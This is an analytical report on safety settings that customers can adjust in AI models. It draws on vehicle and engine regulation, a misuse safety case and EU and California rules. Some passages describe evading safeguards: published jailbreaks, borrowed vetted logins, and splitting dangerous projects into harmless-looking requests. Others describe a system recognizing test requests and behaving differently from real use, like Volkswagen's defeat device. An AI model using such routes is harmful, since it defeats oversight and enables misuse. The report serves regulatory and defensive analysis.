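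OpenAI also has a trusted access program for cybersecurity, which places fewer restrictions on verified defenders than on ordinary users. In April 2026 it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. A tester can assume that Fable and Mythos have the same capabilities, but can't assume this of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber, because fine-tuning changes the weights. But if each OpenAI version answers every request itself, a tester can treat each as a fixed policy and doesn't have to work out which model produced which answer.

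Anthropic could have built Fable's restrictions into its weights in the same way. That would have removed the fallback and the problems it caused, but Anthropic would have had to test two models for dangerous capabilities instead of one. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic could test them by themselves on a collection of harmful cyber exchanges, and Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of them. Anthropic can also correct a classifier without retraining the model, as its quick change to the AI-development safeguard suggests. But because the classifiers can change so quickly, a test result can go out of date within days.

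Both tiers share some trained limits, because Mythos also has harmlessness training. An outsider would find it hard to measure how much those limits contribute. Anthropic gives some of its contracted evaluators versions with or without harmlessness training, but it now requires external evaluators to keep the blocking classifiers on during prompt injection tests, because an unrestricted model in an evaluator's hands is a security risk. So only Anthropic and those it chooses to trust can compare Fable's behavior with and without its safeguards.

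## Tesla driving profiles and adjustable engines: how regulators treat selectable settings

Anthropic decides which outsiders may test Claude without its safeguards. Carmakers have less control over who examines their products, because US regulators can demand information, inspect engines and test them at settings the maker didn't choose. Two of them have had to judge products whose behavior depends on a setting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has dealt with driving profiles in Tesla's cars, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rules for engines that owners or mechanics can adjust.

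### The recall over rolling stops

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to stay in control. In the beta version, drivers chose a profile that set how assertively the car drove. Some profiles let the car go without stopping through an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with NHTSA that January, lists seven conditions for a "rolling stop". The driver had to enable the function in the profile settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour, and every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The software also needed a clear view, and had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car would stop completely.

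Tesla didn't name the profiles in its filing. Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, reports that the descriptions of both "Average" and "Assertive" said "may perform rolling stops". Claims Journal (2022) mentions only Assertive, which drivers had to opt into. If Stumpf is right, the unlawful behavior wasn't confined to Assertive, and a driver who picked Average might not have expected it.

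Tesla says it introduced the function in October 2020. The company met with NHTSA about the function twice in January 2022 and decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars. An over-the-air software update, sent starting in early February, removed the function, and Tesla said later releases wouldn't include it. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to it.

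Tesla said 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, although the function worked only if a driver had enabled it. A car therefore counted as defective if its driver *could* turn the function on. The recall went ahead even though a lawful setting was available and drivers had to choose the unlawful one. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the problem a defect relating to motor vehicle safety. It removed the option for everyone rather than proposing a clearer warning or a less prominent menu, which replaced a runtime setting with something closer to a fixed constraint.

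However, Tesla made the decision voluntarily, so no court ruled on whether a driver's consent could be a defense. The case was also easy because, as Stumpf notes, most states require a full stop, so in those states the function broke the law whenever it operated. And because Tesla had programmed it deliberately, NHTSA didn't have to estimate how often the violation occurred. Developers rarely program a language model to give a particular harmful answer. Such answers appear at some rate, so a regulator would need a way to measure that rate and a limit on it.

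### The "Mad Max" inquiry

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about a new driving profile called Mad Max. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla had said it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile. Some drivers had reported on social media that it could exceed the speed limit. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws.

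Although the driver chooses the profile, NHTSA was questioning the manufacturer at the time. Drivers have a duty to obey traffic law, and manufacturers have a duty to fix defects. In the rolling-stop case, the driver's duty didn't remove the manufacturer's.

The Mad Max profile is harder to judge than a rolling stop because drivers can already speed by pressing the accelerator, and whether a speed is legal depends on the road. A regulator would need to know how the car behaves in each profile. Earlier that month, NHTSA opened a broader investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) describes cars running red lights and driving in the wrong direction.

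Such totals can't show whether one profile is more dangerous than another unless the agency also knows the miles driven in each. If an assertive profile accounted for 5% of the miles and 20% of the incidents, its incident rate per mile would be 4.75 times that of the other profiles combined. Some of that difference could still come from the drivers who choose it, who might use faster roads or supervise less carefully. Running every profile over the same routes would give a fairer comparison.

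### Which engine settings must meet the standard

The EPA's rule on adjustable engines is more explicit about settings. An engine must meet all the requirements at any setting in its "practically adjustable range", not just the recommended one. The rule (40 CFR 1068.50) applies to many kinds of engine from model year 2027.

The rule covers features whose design lets someone adjust them to affect performance, such as the ratio of air to fuel. It doesn't cover the bolts that hold an engine together, although a mechanic can loosen them. For physical adjustments, the EPA considers how much time and money the change takes:

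| Engine power | Who could make the change | Time | Cost of parts (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | A typical user with ordinary tools | Up to 15 minutes | Up to $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | A qualified mechanic with ordinary tools | Up to 60 minutes | Up to $60 |
| Over 560 kW | A qualified mechanic with any available tools | Up to 60 minutes | No limit |

A setting is in the range if someone can reach it within these limits. The costs exclude labor and tools, and the rule does not count extraordinary measures such as drilling through a protective cap.

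Software settings have no time limit. Every operating mode a user can select counts, as does any change an experienced mechanic could make with available tools, including devices that alter computer code. If the manufacturer sells reprogramming software that independent mechanics could use, all the settings it offers count too.

The EPA exempts a parameter if any change that affects emissions also makes the engine run badly enough for operators to notice. Few AI settings would qualify, because someone who wants dangerous instructions won't regard a more permissive model as broken.

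### How a manufacturer can narrow the range

A manufacturer can exclude a setting from an engine's adjustable range by making it hard to reach. It can shear off the head of an adjusting screw at the factory, or recess the screw and seal it under a plug. For software, it can protect the engine's control module with a password or encryption, as long as it also keeps the password or key from spreading. The engine then doesn't have to meet the standard at the locked settings, so adequate protection can replace testing at those settings.

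The EPA, not the manufacturer, has the final say on whether the lock is good enough. If the manufacturer's maintenance instructions explain how to make an adjustment, the agency will conclude that people are likely to make it. The agency can also buy engines and try to get past the stops. If it learns that owners are reaching a supposedly locked setting, it can require a wider adjustable range for a later model year.

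Counsel Stack's *Adjustable parameters* reproduces an older rule for passenger vehicles that works similarly. A parameter counts as sealed if changing it takes more than half an hour or costs more than $20 in 1978 dollars. It does not count as sealed if service manuals describe a routine way around the seal, or if evidence from vehicles in use suggests that people are likely to get around it. The EPA can also overrule a manufacturer that used poor engineering judgment and run the tests at settings it chooses itself.

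The idea of a practically reachable range applies well to AI. A limit on a preference weight works as a lock if the developer's servers enforce it, but not if users can download LambdaMix's adapters and mix them themselves. The secret string that turned on the unfiltered mode in Si and colleagues' model is a password in the EPA's sense.

For things that need refilling or recharging, such as a fluid tank or a hybrid battery, the EPA may exclude part of the range if engines are sufficiently unlikely to operate there. That makes sense when people have little reason to seek out the excluded condition. Copying this exclusion for AI settings would be dangerous, because a person seeking harm would look for the most permissive setting however rarely other people used it.

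### When testing the default mode is enough

The EPA takes a different approach to the advertised range of battery-electric cars. Its letter to manufacturers on how to test cars with selectable modes such as "eco" and "sport" covers only driving range and energy efficiency, and it isn't legally binding (EPA, 2022). Each combination of settings counts as a mode, so three controls with three positions each produce 27 modes, and some vehicles may have more than 100.

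If a car returns to its default mode at every start, the manufacturer can test that mode alone. If several modes "latch", so that the car restarts in whichever one the driver last chose, the manufacturer can either test the best and worst of them and average the results, or test only the worst. If the range is 300 miles in the best mode and 240 in the worst, it could advertise 270 or 240. A mode also counts as latching if a particular driver's key starts the car in it, so the manufacturer can't ignore a mode just because only some drivers get it automatically.

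Regulators treat range labels and emission standards differently because the numbers have different uses. A buyer wants to know how far the car will usually go, so a typical mode or an average is informative. An emission standard is a limit, so an engine that exceeds it in any selectable mode violates it. A harm rate measured only at an AI model's default setting helps predict ordinary use, as the range label does, but it can't show that the model stays within a limit at every setting.

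Even for labels, manufacturers have to test in a mode that represents typical driving. Sidley's *New EPA Guidance Clarifies Defeat Device Prohibitions* (2022), a law firm's summary, warns that they may face enforcement action if they don't. The EPA may also test a second mode if a manufacturer's website or customer service staff recommend a mode other than the default. An AI developer's documentation could serve as similar evidence of which settings customers use.

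Testing just the worst mode works only if someone can identify it in advance. Engineers can usually predict which settings will drain a battery faster, but predictions about which settings will make a language model less safe have been unreliable. For example, Latif and colleagues found that extra reasoning made Qwen3 less safe.

### Volkswagen: a mode that only the test could reach

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran their full emission controls during a test and reduced them in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

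In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted using the software to deceive regulators and customers. Its engineers had realized they couldn't design a diesel engine that met the stricter US standards and still appealed to enough buyers. The software was a "defeat device", which broadly means a feature that weakens emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to encounter. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect the vehicle from damage. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

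Drivers of Volkswagen's diesels couldn't select the clean mode or the dirty one, so a rule requiring tests of every selectable mode would have missed the problem. More laboratory tests wouldn't have helped either, because the cars would have passed each time. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, with a 2014 analysis that raised questions about the cars' emissions in actual use. Regulators demanded an explanation, and the company eventually disclosed a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA then added screening for defeat devices to its oversight.

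An AI system could show the same gap between test and use without any intent to cheat. For example, if Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's harm rate measured only with the Claude.ai system prompt, the figure would have badly misled API customers who used no system prompt. To catch this, an auditor could send the same test requests through an ordinary customer account and compare the results. A system that recognized the test requests could still evade this check, so the auditor would also need evidence from ordinary traffic.

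### How far the comparison carries

Engines are easier to regulate than language models partly because a laboratory can measure nitrogen oxides and compare the result with a legal limit. A language model's measured harm rate depends on the judge and its instructions. A regulator would therefore have to specify the prompts, the judge and the limit before a requirement to comply at every setting had a definite meaning.

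The number of settings is a bigger obstacle. The EPA treats all of an engine's programmable parameters, except those that users can select, as a single parameter. A regulator could treat a system prompt the same way, but the parameter's range would include every text that fits in the prompt. An approved list, like the one proposed for Controllable Safety Alignment, would narrow that range, much as a seal limits how far a screw on an engine can be turned.

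Section 1068.50 requires compliance throughout the range but does not prescribe a test at every point. The manufacturer takes the risk that the EPA will test a setting it did not. An AI auditor could likewise choose settings after the developer has made its claim. Random choices work well only when bad settings are common. If 5% of configurations break the limit and a test always reveals it, 20 random picks have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 2,560 template configurations in Zhang and colleagues' work is bad, the same 20 picks have less than a 1% chance of finding it. The auditor would do better to pick the configurations that look most likely to fail.

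Time and cost limits also need rethinking for AI. Each engine has to be adjusted separately, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can be discovered once and then copied. Discovery might take 1,000 hours, far beyond any limit in the EPA's table, but if copying takes a minute, the total for 10,000 users is about seven minutes each. The engine rule partly covers this problem. For mid-sized engines, making a special tool to defeat a seal counts as an extraordinary measure, but buying one doesn't once it is on sale online. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak would bring new settings into the reachable range as soon as someone published it, and the developer would have to block it or show that the model still met the limit when people used it.

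## A safety case for misuse safeguards, extended to several settings

An AI developer who wants to promise that misuse will stay within a limit at every setting needs an argument to support that promise. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. That assistant has a single set of safeguards, so the argument needs extending to cover an adjustable model.

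### The claim and the people it covers

The top claim is that, with its safeguards in place, the assistant doesn't add more than a threshold amount of expected large-scale harm. The developer chooses the unit of harm, which could be deaths per year or financial damage. Clymer and colleagues give no figure for the threshold, so a developer would have to work one out from the risk levels in its own safety policy.

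The safety case assumes that, without safeguards, the assistant could meaningfully help someone planning such harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and has to show that the safeguards work. The safeguards are refusal training, filters on requests and responses, identity checks, account bans, daily patches, and payments to people who report jailbreaks.

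The case covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The case also covers only one route to harm, such as writing a computer virus, and relies on experts to confirm that the assistant couldn't raise risk above the threshold in any other way.

### From red-teaming to expected harm

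Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. People paid to get around the safeguards, called a red team, then try to get those requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards. For each member of the team, the developer then plots a curve of how many requests they got answered in a given time.

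Several choices deliberately favor the attackers. The red team is more skilled than the novices it stands in for, can start with the easiest requests, and can use jailbreaks it finds online. Bans would slow the work, so the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account, adds time to their score, and lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

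The next step turns time into harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk in any scenario as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce p(t) by making everything take longer. If an unrestricted assistant would answer Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days over r requests, then

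p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unrestricted( r/Q ).

Suppose a project needs 300 answers, and an unrestricted assistant would supply ten a day, or all of them in 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the project takes 90. If 40% of attempts last at least 30 days but only 5% last at least 90, the safeguards cut the number of attempts that get all 300 answers by a factor of eight.

The developer compares the threshold with the "uplift", which is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the unrestricted assistant's success curve. This must be a mistake, because the uplift could then never be positive, however weak the safeguards were.) Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose assumptions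 that err on the side of caution.

### Responding after release

The developer's policies are to release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keep red-teaming it for as long as people use it, and correct any dangerous change within one month. To correct a change, the developer could improve a safeguard or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, so the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice needs time to carry out an attempt. Both the month and the inputs are placeholders. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

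### What changes when there are several settings

AISI calls this one path among several in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and expects developers to adapt it. This reference adds the extension to several settings.

Two of the original claims fail once customers can change a runtime setting. One is that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those deployed. The other is that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. The setting may let a customer weaken the safeguards with the developer's permission. Clymer and colleagues mention that developers might give verified groups, such as university virologists, access to more dangerous models, but they don't include this in their safety case.

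For an adjustable model, the top claim should be that the *total* expected harm from all permitted settings stays below the threshold. It isn't enough for each setting to pass separately, because three access tiers that each contribute 40% of the permitted harm add up to 120%. Four arguments could support the claim, and most developers would need more than one.

### Testing every setting

The developer could show that a red team attacked every setting and that the total risk was acceptable. This requires proof that the list of settings is complete. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) studies how engineers can write one safety argument for a family of products, such as medical devices with different features. When engineers split a claim into cases, the argument is sound only if the cases together cover everything in the original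 claim. The argument would therefore fail if the developer overlooked a setting, such as the Azure option that lets a single request override the operator's filter. It would also fail if a setting were mislabelled, as when Gray Swan's tests "without thinking" turned out to have used reasoning.

Listing and testing every setting isn't enough if people can switch settings partway through a project. Suppose a project needs answers to 100 requests. Setting A makes half of them easy to get, at one hour each, and the other half hard, at 20 hours each. Setting B does the reverse. A red team that tested each setting separately would report 1,050 hours for each. Someone who used whichever setting made each request easy would need only 100 hours. The red team therefore has to be able to switch settings whenever customers can.

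### Letting one setting bound the rest

The developer could instead red-team only the worst-case setting, but it would then have to prove that evading the safeguards takes at least as long at every other setting, for every request that matters. For filters, the nested-threshold proof establishes most of this, but it doesn't cover people who rephrase a request after a block. There is no comparable proof for preference weights or written policies.

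This argument fails if the harm rate can rise as the setting gets stricter. Suppose the loosest setting produced 10 harmful answers in 3,000 independent tests and a stricter one produced 24. Chance alone would rarely create such a gap, so the developer could no longer treat the loosest setting's harm rate as an upper bound. Developers have reason to be cautious, because in Anthropic's comparison Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 despite having more safeguards.

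Clymer and colleagues' simulation suggests that the risk from the assistant with no safeguards is a more reliable bound. If that risk were below the threshold, the risk from every safeguarded setting of the same model should be too, except for settings that send requests to a different model. But a developer who could show this wouldn't need to rely on safeguards.

### Restricting dangerous settings to vetted people

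A third argument is that only vetted people can use the dangerous settings. The developer has to show that its checks screen out people who would misuse those settings, and that nobody can use them without passing the checks.

The original case doesn't cover the vetted users themselves, because they are experts, not novices. Experts may already know most of what a novice would have to ask, so they might need fewer answers to cause harm. The developer needs separate estimates for experts of how often they would attempt misuse, how likely they are to succeed without the assistant, and how much the assistant would help them.

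The argument fails if a novice can borrow a vetted customer's login. The novice then has nothing to evade, so E(r) shrinks to the time it takes to get the login. The novices in the case have up to $30,000, so the restriction won't stop them if a login sells for less than that. In the original plan, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. It could watch the price of logins in the same way.

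The developer can cancel a shared login within minutes of noticing it, but a login that two people share carefully might go unnoticed for longer than the one-month limit. The developer could test this by having people share a test account and timing how long its staff take to detect it.

### Keeping a fixed floor at every setting

The last argument is that a fixed floor blocks the most serious harms whatever the other settings are. The developer has to show that the floor covers every route to harm that counts towards the threshold, and that it still works when every other setting is at its most permissive. If both are true, the developer can let customers adjust how the model handles less serious matters without affecting the safety case.

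The argument fails if any setting lets a listed harm through, as some customer policies did in tests of PACT. It also fails if an outage leaves requests unfiltered, as can happen on Azure, or if a dangerous project can be split into requests that each look harmless.

A floor often conflicts with the reason for offering a restricted tier. A biologist developing a vaccine may need the answers the floor blocks. If the developer exempts the biologist, the floor no longer holds at every setting, and the safety case needs a separate argument about vetting for the exempt tier.

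### When a small tier carries most of the risk

Suppose a developer offers a public tier and a restricted one. All the figures are invented. The "added chance of success" is people's chance of success with the assistant minus their chance without it.

| | Public tier | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Misuse attempts per year | 100 | 0.01 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 0.1% | 10% |
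| Damage per success | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $1 million |

In both tiers, one user in a million attempts misuse each year. An attempt in the restricted tier causes 1,000 times as much expected damage, but the tier has only one ten-thousandth as many users, so it adds a tenth as much risk as the other tier. If the threshold is $20 million a year, the total of $11 million is below it.

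The restricted tier accounts for most of the risk once it has more than one attempt every ten years. At one every five years, it would contribute $20 million of a $30 million total, and the developer would have to withdraw the tier or improve its safeguards. The rate could rise that high if the tier attracted people who wanted weaker safeguards so they could misuse the model. It would reach one every ten years if the tier grew to 100,000 users who were no more dangerous than the first 10,000.

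A shared login could have a larger effect. If one of the 100 people who attempt misuse through the public tier each year borrowed a vetted login, expected damage would rise by about $100 million. Even if a novice could do only a tenth as much damage with that login as an expert, the increase would be about $10 million, which would still put the total over the threshold.

A good safety record can't rule this out. If the developer detects no attempts in the restricted tier for a year, the 95% upper confidence bound is still about three attempts a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 30 such years, even if the developer caught every attempt. The developer therefore has to test its vetting and login security directly instead of waiting for incidents.

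### The criticism from safety engineering

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart from this tradition. Established safety cases follow a system from early design until it goes out of use, while those for AI mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues include Clymer and colleagues' case in this criticism.

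Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft. An aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. An AI developer who shows only that testers found no serious problem has left out most of the argument that its model is safe. They want developers to record each hazard, what they did about it at each stage, and who accepted the remaining risk.

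They also recommend a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer must keep reducing risk, even after meeting a threshold, until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the two-tier example, physical security keys for 10,000 vetted users might cost $50 each, or $500,000 in total. If the keys halved the restricted tier's expected damage, they would save $500,000 in the first year alone. The developer would therefore have to provide them, although the total risk was already below the threshold.

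Clymer and colleagues can reply that they call a safety case an ongoing process, and that theirs continues after release with constant red-teaming and a deadline for corrections. The criticism applies more strongly to the period before release. For example, they discuss removing dangerous material from the training data in their appendix, but their case doesn't cover whether the developer should have done so.

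Established safety-case practice also has weaknesses. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. It also warns that a safety case can become a paper exercise, as a review found after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Following established practice more closely would probably improve the AI cases, but wouldn't by itself show that their conclusions are right.

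If a developer adds a setting after approval, the engineering approach requires them to run more tests, record the new hazards, consider whether a narrower setting would meet the same need, and name someone to accept the remaining risk. Under Murphy and colleagues' method, the developer also can't rely on old evidence for the new setting. When a family of products changes, the method sorts configurations into three groups: those the old evidence still covers, those whose evidence someone needs to recheck, and those whose safety argument needs revising. A new configuration always goes into the last group, however similar it is to the others.

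Under that method, existing evidence for unchanged configurations can remain valid. This works for medical devices that customers use separately, but it can fail for an AI model whose users can switch settings. In the earlier example with 100 requests, exploiting setting A alone took 1,050 hours. Adding setting B cut the time to 100 hours, even though A hadn't changed. The developer would therefore have to repeat the red-teaming with both settings available.

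### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Another objection is that testing a model can't establish whether it is safe, because safety depends on how people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other urgent message from work. Only the linked page or the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

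They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners that block dangerous links. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think misuse is easier to identify from an account's whole history than from one request. They would still use red-teaming, but to give early warning of what attackers can do with AI.

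Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Clymer and colleagues' case fits this view because it combines refusal training with filters, identity checks and bans. It also measures how much harm the assistant adds beyond what people could do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want evaluators to measure added risk, so their objection applies much more strongly to a safety score for a model alone than to this case.

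Runtime settings support part of their argument. Fable and Mythos behave differently with the same weights, so the weights alone can't determine how much harm the system does. But they do largely determine the model's capabilities.

After approval, a developer can usually reuse the capability tests for a new setting that only loosens a filter, but needs new estimates of the effort evasion takes, the number of likely attempts and the damage from each attempt. If the new setting also gives the model more tools or more time to reason, the developer needs to repeat the capability tests too.

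A safety case depends on who uses the setting as much as on the technology. If the developer offers every university student a setting that was approved for 10,000 vetted biologists, the old safety case no longer applies, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed. Habli and colleagues would also require an argument about what happens when people use a system outside its intended context. For the biologists' setting, that means estimating in advance the harm someone could do with a borrowed login.

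## The EU Code of Practice and what an outside auditor must be able to check

Developers don't have to use Clymer and colleagues' safety case template, but in the European Union, companies that offer the most advanced AI models have a legal duty to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet that duty. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, expects it to serve as a benchmark even for those that don't.

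The Code has no rule specifically for adjustable safety settings, so its general rules determine whether a new or looser setting creates a duty.

### What counts as a model

The Code covers "systemic" risks, which come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. Developers must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code does not cover a setting that only controls whether a children's story may mention wine.

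Under the Code, one model can have many versions, including versions with different safety measures. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are clearly two versions of one model. A model run at two different content-filter thresholds probably also counts as two versions, because the Code lists filtering among its safety measures. Preference weights are harder to classify. The Code requires developers to describe the versions they offer and how their risks differ, but LambdaMix accepts any weight from 0 to 1, so developers cannot describe each one separately.

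The developer has to consider all the model versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safety measures, and widely used versions. The developer therefore can't leave out a permissive setting just because few customers choose it.

### What the evaluations must cover

The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full range of abilities and tendencies. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of likely misusers and the tools and software that customers are likely to use with the model. If misusers can choose the setting, matching them means testing the worst-case setting. This is probably the best argument that the Code requires such a test, although the text doesn't state that requirement.

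The Code's examples of elicitation include giving the model more computing time or better tools, fine-tuning it and improving the prompts. These methods mostly reveal what a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practice with this part of the Code and gives similar examples, such as flexible limits on text length in cybersecurity tests. A developer could satisfy this part of the Code by testing one version with no safeguards, without learning how often the model produces harm at each public setting.

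Under a separate rule, the more a developer relies on a safeguard to justify release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against deliberate attacks. The developer must also consider how far people have "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" the safeguard. This rule seems to cover optional filters, because a customer who turns one off has deactivated it, even though the developer permits this.

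The Code does not set a maximum harm rate, a sample size or a confidence level. One of its examples of how a developer might show that its results are sound is rerunning evaluations with safeguards of different strengths. This comes close to testing a range of settings, but a developer can use other methods instead.

### Independent evaluators

Developers must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. The evaluators can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Outside evaluation isn't required if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

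Evaluation teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. After release, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures for the risk in question. With Anthropic's tiers, that version may differ by risk, because the loosest version for cybersecurity may be strict about biology.

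Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that the version with the fewest safety measures isn't always the most harmful. The Code doesn't give evaluators an explicit right to test every intermediate setting. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Evaluators who tested 21 settings one after another in that time would have less than a day for each.

### When a change requires a new assessment

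Before release, the developer sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed model to customers. Applied to runtime settings, these rules seem to give the following results:

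| Change | Does it require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a tier with fewer safeguards | Very probably, before release, because this creates a new version |
| The developer adds a looser filter option | Probably, if it materially raises the risk |
| The developer lets the model reason for longer | Yes, if the effect is material; the Code names extra computing power as an example |
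| An operator moves a weight within the range already assessed | Probably not, because the original assessment should cover the range |
| A customer writes a new safety policy | No clear duty for each policy, but a material change in how customers use the model would count |

The developer makes the first judgment about what is "material". If it hasn't measured the harm rate at a new setting, such as Qwen3's reasoning mode, it may have no grounds to believe the risk has changed.

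The exception for models "similarly safe" to an earlier one has a related weakness. One condition is that the new version scores no higher on short capability tests, which a model with a looser filter would usually meet because its abilities are unchanged. Another condition is that there are no known differences in safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. This should rule out a model with a loosened filter, but could miss a setting whose effect nobody has studied.

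The Code also requires the report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. This would help auditors if developers included settings among those conditions. A developer could write, for example, that the argument holds only while the weight on helpfulness stays at or below 0.6. Raising that limit would then clearly require an update to the report.

### Foreseeable misuse and substantial modification

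The Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which also regulates "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of these systems to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This assessment should cover the loosest setting the provider offers. Choosing a setting the provider offers is hardly misuse, but the assessment should cover it even if it were.

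Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the provider assessed preference weights from 0.2 to 0.6, changing the weight within that range isn't a substantial modification, but extending the range to 1 could be. Providers therefore benefit from declaring the whole range at the start, provided the original assessment covers it. These rules start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in December 2027.

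For general-purpose models, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm. Responsibility also tends to stay with the original developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and changing a runtime setting involves no training.

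### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new or "substantially modified" model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk.

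The developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A looser setting therefore requires a new report only if it meets the developer's own criteria, unless those criteria conflict with the law. The developer must disclose in the report how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require it to involve them. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented results from its strictest setting as if they covered every setting might break that rule.

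### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

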